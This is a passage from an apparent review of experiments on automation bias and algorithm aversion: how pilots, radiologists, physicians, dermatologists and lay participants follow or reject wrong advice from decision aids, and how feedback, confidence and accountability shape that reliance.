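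According to Skitka's report, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 84. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled well and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people kept reacting the same way, an aid for this task would do more harm than good only when it failed on more than about one event in five.

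Professional pilots made a similar mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots knew of five other indicators they could check, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. They then wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

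### Radiologists and a simulated aid

The clearest measurement of how people follow wrong advice in their own jobs comes from breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

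| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct. Experience made a clear difference only when the advice was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggested categories that were too high. In a clinic, such errors could lead to needless scans and biopsies.

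The researchers, not an AI, chose these suggestions, and 30% of the last 40 were wrong. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 62% of those 40 images correctly, less than the 70% they would get by accepting every suggestion. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong, the same radiologist would be right about 79% of the time.

However, it is far from certain that the same rates would apply in practice. People may check an aid less carefully if it is almost always right, so they could be more likely to miss each error. The errors in the experiments may also be unrealistic. A working system tends to fail on particular kinds of image, some of which people find hard too, while an experimenter can attach a wrong category to any image. Also, no patient's treatment depended on the participants' answers.

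For these reasons, Sánchez's critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concludes that the experiment shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists but does not estimate how large the effect is in routine screening. Trials with real patients, such as the large Swedish mammography trial, are a better guide to that.

Another weakness is that Dratsch and colleagues compared good advice with bad advice but not with no advice. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time with the prompts.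 Here specialists made the same kind of omission error as in the flight simulator. But the study is small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

### Newer clinical experiments

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations without first committing to a diagnosis of their own. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

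About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received the faulty set scored 73% on reasoning quality, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the harm was confined to the three faulty cases, their reasoning scores were about 28 points lower on each.

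The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the faulty set made physicians perform worse than they would have without advice. It also had no untrained group. Sánchez points out that the training clearly did not prevent the problem but may have reduced it.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more reassuring result from a simulation at Imperial College London. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians took part in a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physicians first chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine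 were about to give it automatically.

Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extremely high or low doses. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion but did not stop the dose.

Over the 228 decisions, the physicians let about 13 unsafe doses through and stopped about 44 safe ones. Rejecting good advice was the more common error, although some of those 44 refusals may have been reasonable because the best dose in sepsis is unknown. Conditions also favoured the physicians. They had no time pressure, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have led them to overestimate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice.

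In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians. Each saw 21 short written cases with the AI's recommendation already on the screen, and 11 of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

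These figures allow a rough comparison of how well each group told bad advice from good. The signal detection measure of this ability, d′, is about 1.5 for the physicians in the intensive-care simulation and about 1.0 for the nurses. The physicians caught more bad advice partly because they recognised it better and partly because they were more inclined to reject advice of any kind.

The nurses' decisions to accept or reject recommendations were right 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every one. But they learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and gained or lost points accordingly. Most overseers get much less feedback, and even with it the nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, so doubting a recommendation did not always lead them to reject it.

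Researchers wrote or altered the bad advice in all of these clinical experiments, except perhaps the eye-tracking study. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) instead used a real system that happened to perform poorly. It had done well on its laboratory test images but was right for only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital.

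Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three examinations from that set. They gave their own answer first, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. It also did not help students with images that showed an injury or disease. Participants' trust in the system fell during the study.

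### Dermatologists who kept to their own view

Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reports the opposite tendency in an online experiment with 223 German dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. They rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". Then the AI's estimate appeared beside their own, and they could change their answer. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on five of the images.

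In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82 (14%). Dermatologists therefore corrected more answers than they spoiled, and overall accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, whereas accepting every suggestion would have raised it to 79%.

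This looks like algorithm aversion, but nobody had told the dermatologists how accurate they were, and many may have assumed they could do better than 80%. The scoring also missed some of the advice's influence, because an answer near the middle of the slider counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 towards a correct estimate of 80 would still count as having failed to use the advice. Even so, the dermatologists moved on average only about a tenth of the way to the AI's estimate.

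Because the dermatologists answered twice, Küper's counts also show how much of the final error came from the advice.

| | Correct before seeing the advice | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Images with right advice | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Images with wrong advice | 51.0% | 43.9% |

Wrong advice added about ten points to the gap of more than 26 points in the last column. The other 16 existed before anyone saw the AI's estimate, because the five images with wrong advice were harder.

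Harder images may also explain part of the fall in accuracy that Dratsch and colleagues measured in mammography. With wrong advice, the dermatologists' accuracy was 44%, close to the 46% for very experienced radiologists, yet the dermatologists hardly used their aid. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists is much more difficult to explain this way.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparisons between them are only suggestive. The last column of this table also mixes different measures.

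| Experiment | When the advice appeared | How people could check it | How often wrong advice prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator, Skitka and colleagues | During the task | By reading an accurate gauge | Students followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues | With the image | By interpreting the image themselves | 54% to 80% of ratings were wrong |
| Written cases, Choudhury and colleagues | With the case | By working out the diagnosis themselves | Participants accepted 50% of wrong advice |
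| Intensive care, Festor and colleagues | After a first judgment | By comparing an extreme dose with their own | Physicians did not stop 17% of unsafe doses |
| Skin lesions, Küper | After a first judgment | By interpreting the image again | Dermatologists gave up 14% of right answers |

In most of the studies that compare levels of expertise, people with more of it are less likely to follow wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Without AI, the inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable. When the AI marked a false finding on those scans, they called only seven unremarkable. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

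Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even larger difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians who assessed children's records. When the advice was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. But judging from the reported percentages, these figures rest on four decisions by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians.

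Some of the apparent benefit of experience may also come from how researchers count errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of 20 residents in breast imaging, found that those with more training followed wrong estimates much less. The study counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. That would include mistakes residents would have made without the AI, and beginners make more mistakes.

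Expertise cannot explain the difference between the radiologists and the dermatologists. Dermatologists with five years' experience or less improved by under one percentage point with the AI, much like their senior colleagues. Seniority also made no clear difference to whether intensive care staff stopped unsafe doses.

Ease of checking is another possible explanation. Sánchez suggests that people use AI well when it marks a spot on an image that they can inspect, and badly when it supplies a conclusion that takes as much work to check as to reach. The intensive-care result fits, because an extreme dose stands out. The flight-simulator result fits less well. A glance at a gauge would have shown that each wrong instruction was wrong, but the students were busy with the joystick and often did not look, or did not act on what they saw. The dermatologists resisted most wrong advice even though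 they had nothing easy to check.

The results in the table correspond more closely to whether people made their own judgment before seeing the advice. People followed wrong advice least often in the two experiments where they had already committed to an answer. They could compare the advice with that answer, and perhaps they also wanted to defend it. This would explain why both groups were good at resisting wrong advice but also rejected a good deal of sound advice.

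Whether the adviser is a machine may matter less. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

Order is the most likely main reason for the difference, though recognisable errors and expertise probably gave some extra protection. The dermatologists are probably the closest match for Swiss avalanche forecasters, who are also experienced and make their own proposals. If the comparison holds, ignoring a good model may be a bigger risk for the forecasters than following a bad one. The comparison is weaker now that forecasters can see the model's output while they work.

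### Tests of the proposed remedies

The obvious remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the aid's advice. None of these experiments randomly assigned the order, so its effect remains unproven. Judging first probably also makes people more attached to their own answers, including wrong ones. Küper's dermatologists all judged first, and they left nine out of ten correctable errors in place. Where the aid is much better than its users, this attachment could make results worse. Judging first makes more sense where the aid and its users are about equally good and make different mistakes.

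Dratsch's other proposed remedies include showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America.

Showing probabilities can make decisions worse. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed ultrasound images of breast tissue, first alone and then with an AI that was 81% accurate overall. High confidence scores made the clinicians trust the AI more, but also led them to rely on it too much and diagnose less accurately. Low scores made them slower and less inclined to agree with the AI.

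People evidently paid attention to the scores, so the scores would help only if they were low when the AI was wrong. The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results. People also had to enter their own diagnosis only when they disagreed with the AI, which made agreeing less work.

A warning from outside the aid may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases, three with faulty advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied those ratings. Physicians with the extra cues scored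 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit may have come more from better information than from greater vigilance. The traffic light was in effect a second opinion from three other models, whose errors probably overlapped only partly with ChatGPT's. An AI that rates its own answers has no such independent source, and may rate its wrong answers as highly as its right ones. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects.

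Explanations have done less well. In the intensive-care simulation, the AI's screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. Eye tracking of 19 physicians showed 37% more fixations on the screen when the advice was unsafe, but no significant increase in fixations on the explanations. The physicians also didn't look back more at the patient's chart and monitor. They seem to have noticed the odd dose by comparing it with what they already knew, without investigating how the AI had reached it.

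Rainey and colleagues' heatmaps did not protect radiographers from the AI's errors either. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that a separate method calculates after the prediction, so they may not reflect what the model did. A plausible explanation can increase trust without helping anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

In a second flight-simulator experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor showing the word "Verify" with every instruction reduced errors. Telling students that they must check each instruction had no clear effect. Students whose training described the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. This training did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a missing alert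 gives people no cue to start checking.

A colleague can also persuade a physician to follow wrong advice. Festor and colleagues had the nurse argue for the unsafe dose in one case per physician, and two junior physicians out of 38 gave way. Senior help was more promising, since physicians asked for it in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Juniors asked far more often than seniors. The experiment did not include the senior colleagues' answers, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors they would have caught.

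### When the aid is better than the doctors

These experiments mostly pair competent people with aids that are wrong in a fifth to a half of cases. Some current systems are much more accurate. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

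Wrongly overriding an aid does more harm when the aid is this accurate. In 100 of the very hard cases, it makes 17 errors. A physician who overrode 10% of its correct diagnoses would lose about eight correct answers and would have to correct nearly half of those errors to make up for them. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, the physician would lose six correct answers and would have to correct only six of its 40 errors.

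However, the comparison does not show how much oversight would add, because the physicians and the AI worked separately and the published percentages do not show how many cases both solved. Out of every 100 cases, the physicians solved 36 and the AI solved 83. If the AI solved all 36 of the physicians' cases, a supervisor with the physicians' knowledge could add nothing, even by always knowing when to step in. If the physicians solved all 17 cases that the AI got wrong, the same supervisor could reach 100.

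An earlier randomised trial that Sánchez reviews suggests that people may gain little from an aid that performs better than they do. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

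## Experiments on feedback and confidence

People who supervise an aid day after day also react to how their recent decisions turned out. After an aid's advice fails, an overseer may trust it less and override it more, or may lose self-confidence and defer to it more, even though the aid made the mistake. Psychologists have seen both reactions in experiments, mostly with students and online volunteers.

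### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In one of their five studies, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School acted as admissions officers. They read real application data and predicted each business student's later success as a percentile among classmates.

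The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the results of their own 15 practice forecasts, the model's, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, and they earned $1 for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer.

The model predicted more accurately than people in all five studies. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the tasks about business students, and 90% to 97% larger in a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Participants who saw both the model's results and people's were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

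Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). These are the averages from the study with 361 people:

| Results seen before the bet | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's mistakes made participants trust it less in all four studies that tested this. In the three studies where participants bet on themselves, seeing their own, larger mistakes did not significantly lower their self-confidence. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster still chose the human.

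The lower ratings of the model may have been fair. It would have earned participants $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it came within five percentiles only about 18% of the time. Someone who expected a sophisticated model to do better had good reason to think less of it. But participants misjudged how the model compared with their own forecasts, which would have earned just $1.38.

Self-confidence also affected the choice. When the researchers paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles, participants felt more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, although their trust in it hardly changed.

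Participants had to bet on the algorithm for every forecast or for none, whereas most overseers can accept one recommendation and reject the next, so the experiment probably understates people's willingness to use an aid. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

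### Why uncertainty makes aversion stronger

Some outcomes are so hard to predict that even the best possible algorithm makes large errors. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, which found that people were less likely to use the best algorithm in such domains. Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that the same increase in error bothers people more when the forecast was perfect than when its error was already large.

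Suppose that people's dissatisfaction with a forecast grows with the square root of its error. An algorithm that is always off by 16 then causes a dissatisfaction of 4. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 36 the other half has a larger average error, 18, but causes an average dissatisfaction of only 3. People may therefore prefer the person, who offers a chance of a perfect forecast, even though the algorithm is more accurate on average.

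In a more predictable domain, the algorithm might always be off by 1 and the person off by 9 half the time. The dissatisfaction would be 1 for the algorithm and 1.5 for the person, so people would choose the algorithm.

A demanding performance goal can also lead people to reject an algorithm. Chicago Booth's *Why we prefer human judgment* describes a study in which researchers told participants that an algorithm usually fell short of the participants' performance goal. The participants kept to their own forecasts even though they expected the algorithm to do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better.

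This preference would be dangerous in avalanche work, where large errors can kill people. But it might arise less easily there, because forecasters rarely see exactly how wrong the model was.

### When people blame themselves

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured people's self-confidence and their trust in an AI separately as their experience with it changed. Their dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, covers 100 participants, who each solved 30 chess puzzles after three practice puzzles.

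For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final move. They learned how good the final move was and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. At problem 20, the AI's accuracy changed without notice, falling from 80% to 20% for some participants and rising from 20% to 80% for the others.

Participants' self-confidence, rather than their trust in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. They often blamed themselves for bad results and kept relying on an AI that performed poorly.

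The feedback may have encouraged this. A player who followed a wrong suggestion learned that the AI's move was bad, but not whether their own first choice would have been better. Poor performance by the AI still lowered players' self-confidence, even though this feedback gave them no evidence about their own skill.

Later work also links low self-confidence to accepting advice. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people with high self-confidence accepted 16% of an AI's recommendations. People with low self-confidence accepted about 40%, even when the AI's stated accuracy was only 51%.

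In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve visual logic puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting its answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). The analysis was exploratory and does not show that confidence caused the difference. A hard puzzle, for example, could both lower people's confidence and give them a good reason to take advice.

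Trust in the aid can matter too. In *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, the Carnegie Mellon University group that ran the chess study asked people to design trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Designers accepted more of the AI's suggestions when they trusted it more and fewer when they were more confident in themselves. Their self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even if it had improved. Self-confidence may therefore have dominated in the chess study because of the task.

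### How bad outcomes can lead to deference

The chess results suggest a feedback loop. A player prefers one move but feels unsure and switches to the AI's move, which turns out badly. The player takes this as a sign of poor skill, loses self-confidence, and so is more likely to accept the AI's suggestion on the next puzzle. If the AI is usually wrong, this will probably lead to another bad move and a further loss of self-confidence.

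The table below shows an imaginary player over three puzzles on which the AI disagrees with the player, assuming that the player's move is right 40% of the time in such cases and the AI's 10%. The player starts with a 40% chance of switching to the AI's move and loses one point of self-confidence after each bad move. The effect of each lost point on that chance comes from Cohen and colleagues' odds ratio.

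| Puzzle | Self-confidence (1 to 5) | Chance of switching to the AI's move | Chance that the final move is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 40% | 72% |
| Second | 3 | 53% | 76% |
| Third | 2 | 66% | 80% |

Confidence probably drops by much less than a full point after each bad move, and the odds ratio comes from different people and puzzles. But even a small drop each time would sustain the loop, as long as the player keeps blaming themselves. A player who blamed the AI and acted on that belief would break out of the loop.

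With a good aid, the same mechanism could work the other way. Success raises self-confidence, which makes people less inclined to accept advice, so they may start to ignore the aid while it is helping them. In either case, the outcome of a joint decision changes a person's view of their own skill, even if the aid was mostly responsible.

This seems to conflict with the result of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants lost trust in the model but kept their self-confidence. Those participants saw separate results for each forecaster, so they could tell which one had made each mistake. They also chose once for all ten forecasts, while the chess players decided again on every puzzle. These differences may explain the conflict, but that is still a guess, because no experiment described here varies them one at a time.

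### Confidence that comes from the aid

An aid can also change people's self-confidence by displaying its own confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 online participants to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. They always gave their own answer and their percentage confidence in it before seeing anything from the AI.

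The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged about 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without help. While they worked with the AI, their self-confidence moved closer to its stated confidence, falling for some who had been more confident than the AI and rising for some who had been less confident. Part of the change lasted after the AI was gone. It made no clear difference whether participants used the AI as an adviser or just watched it decide.

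Participants' self-confidence moved less towards the AI's when they received real-time feedback. Half of the participants learned after every question whether their own answer and any AI answer were right. Their self-confidence moved by about 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 for participants without feedback. After the AI was removed, only the group without feedback remained significantly closer to the AI's confidence than at the start. Li and colleagues attribute this to feedback repeatedly reminding people of their own accuracy.

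As participants' confidence moved towards the AI's, most people's confidence became a worse guide to their own accuracy. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made them more overconfident. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and whose confidence rises from 74% to 78% goes from being 10 points overconfident to 14. Before working with the AI, more accurate participants were slightly more confident than less accurate ones. Afterwards, there was no clear relationship between accuracy and confidence.

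Li and colleagues did not include a group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the rise in self-confidence. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because some people's confidence fell and their accuracy did not improve.

Evidence that receiving advice raises self-confidence is weaker. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a dinner party or a camping trip. A randomly chosen 146 participants saw a plan from ChatGPT for the middle two events. Participants rated their confidence before and after planning each event.

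Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised self-confidence, but its average effect was close to zero. Judging by their figures, advice made people who began unsure slightly more confident than they would otherwise have been, and people who began confident slightly less so. This difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). Advice had no effect on how confident people felt about planning the last event alone.

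In their earlier study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and self-confidence rose more among those who declined it. Together, the two results give little reason to expect a lasting boost in self-confidence from advice.

People can become more confident in an answer without becoming more confident in their own ability. In *As Confidence Aligns*, participants who used the AI as an adviser had an average confidence within about eight points of the AI's for their first answers and within about three points for their final answers. In a 2026 experiment, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with open access to ChatGPT were 7.7 points more confident in their final decisions than those who worked alone. That figure does not measure how they would have rated themselves on the next problem without ChatGPT.

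Good advice does not always make people more confident in a decision. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants decided whether two pictures showed the same person before seeing an AI's answer. When they were wrong and switched to the AI's correct answer, they felt no more confident than when they made errors. They felt more confident when they correctly rejected bad advice. An overseer who judges first may therefore get little sense of success from taking good advice, which could make it harder to learn when to take it.

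### Telling the effects apart

An official who accepts an aid's advice more often after a bad month may have lost self-confidence, or may have correctly worked out that the aid is better at this kind of decision. Accepting advice less often could mean lower trust in the aid or a better understanding of where it fails.

The difference depends partly on calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. A drop in confidence from 90% to 70% improves the calibration of a forecaster who is right 70% of the time, but is unjustified for one who is right 90% of the time.

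| Change | Likely effect on behaviour | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trust in the aid | The overseer overrides more often | Ratings of the aid fall and ratings of oneself do not |
| Lower self-confidence | The overseer defers more often | Ratings of oneself fall and ratings of the aid do not |
| Better calibration | The overseer gets better at choosing when to defer | Ratings move closer to the real accuracy of the person or the aid |

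People can become less confident and better calibrated at the same time, so an experiment needs to measure both confidence and accuracy. For every case, researchers should record the person's answer before the advice, the aid's answer, the final decision and the correct answer. They should also ask separately about the person's self-confidence and trust in the aid, preferably both before and after the person learns the outcome.

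*As Confidence Aligns* uses a standard measure called expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident on 30 days and right on 21 of them (70%), and 60% confident on 10 other days and right on six of them (60%). The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 30/40 × 10 + 10/40 × 0 = 7.5 points.

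However, a low calibration error is not enough for good oversight. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but nobody can tell from that constant figure which days the forecaster needs help. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) therefore examines whether a person's confidence in an answer matches its correctness, and how a mismatch affects their reliance on the AI.

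Comparing average confidence can miss what people learn from feedback. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants saw pairs of texts and judged which one a human had written. Average confidence was almost the same in both conditions, at 4.2 out of 7 with feedback and 4.3 without. But without feedback, people's most confident answers were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. With feedback, confident answers were much more likely to be right.

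*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* found that feedback made no significant difference to people's confidence in their decisions when they worked alone. With an aid, people were more confident if they received feedback. With the better of two aids, for instance, the average confidence rating was 4.0 with feedback and 3.2 without. The ratings alone don't show whether people trusted the aid more or felt more confident in their own use of it.

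Researchers may also need more than one question to measure trust. Suffel (2025), in *Script and Data*, describes an air traffic control task that measures self-confidence, trust and the perceived accuracy of the aid as three variables. An overseer might believe an aid is accurate but still not trust it with a dangerous decision.

### How far this applies to experts

Experiments that make feedback mixed, delayed or misleading seem to be rare, especially with experts. The chess study comes closest to mixed feedback, because the AI became much better or worse partway through. But participants still received an immediate assessment of every final move, and avalanche forecasters get far less feedback than that.

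Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, studied misleading information from an aid. They gave 272 online participants an income prediction task, and most worked with an AI that was wrong in eight of 40 cases. Some participants also saw the AI's confidence, which was misleadingly high in four of those eight cases. Others saw how accurate the AI was for similar people, which was misleading in the same four cases. Both displays still helped people judge when to trust the AI. But everyone learned immediately whether each decision was right, so the experiment cannot show what happens when outcomes themselves are misleading.

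An experiment closer to avalanche work could use past winter days with unusually good records. Forecasters would judge each day, see the model's output and decide whether to close an imaginary road. Some would learn the outcome every time, some only after a delay, and some only when they had left the road open. Researchers could see whether the last group, with its one-sided feedback, became more cautious, deferred more to the model or lost self-confidence.

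Experts may react less strongly than volunteers to a short run of failures because their view of themselves rests on years of experience, but that view can be wrong. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes a survey of about 3,000 tournament chess players, many of whom were overconfident even though they receive regular, accurate and public ratings of their skill. Feedback in avalanche work is much poorer, so it is unlikely to prevent overconfidence there.

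Algorithm aversion may carry over to experts more easily than the loop of self-blame does. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study in which people with more expertise relied less on algorithmic forecasts and performed worse as a result. The German dermatologists who corrected only a tenth of their correctable errors behaved similarly. The evidence for the loop comes mainly from chess puzzles, where a bad move hurt nobody. An expert who blames themselves for a death might lose more self-confidence than any volunteer did, or might stop trusting the aid altogether.

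Using an aid for longer can also change what people think before they see its output. *The Confidence Equation*, in the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes six studies of corporate credit rating. Over three sessions, people's initial estimates became more similar to the AI's suggestions, and their overall accuracy improved. But a person whose estimates have come to resemble the aid's is less likely to catch its mistakes. Swiss forecasters' own proposals may already reflect some of what they have learned from the danger-level model.

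## Experiments on accountability and blame

Accountability could lead overseers to check an aid more carefully or to choose whatever is easiest to defend, and experiments have found signs of both.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock argues that people often look for flaws in their own reasoning if they learn, before seeing the evidence, that they will have to justify their views to someone whose opinions they don't know. He calls this preemptive self-criticism. People who already know what their audience thinks can avoid this effort by agreeing with it. For example, a forecaster who knows that the head of the service admires the computer model can side with the model, while one who doesn't know the head's opinion has to prepare for objections from either direction.

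### Accountability in the flight simulator

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would reduce the errors they had seen in their earlier flight simulator study. Using the same kind of task, they made some students accountable for their overall performance and others only for their accuracy, speed or steering. Another group was not accountable for anything.

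Students held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those held accountable for speed or steering did not. A student accountable for steering has good reason to watch the moving target and little reason to watch the gauges. Similarly, a hospital that holds radiologists accountable for the number of scans they read per hour should not expect this to make them check the AI more carefully.

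The researchers traced omission errors to lapses in attention. Commission errors came partly from not considering other information and partly from believing that the aid's judgment was superior. Accountability may therefore work less well on people who check the gauge but believe the aid anyway.

Mosier and colleagues described two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, in which people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made fewer errors. But in the full report on the pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that the accountability they imposed had no significant effect on performance. The benefit appeared only when they later compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt, but conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more often. Professional pilots may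 also feel so accountable already that an experimenter's instructions add little.

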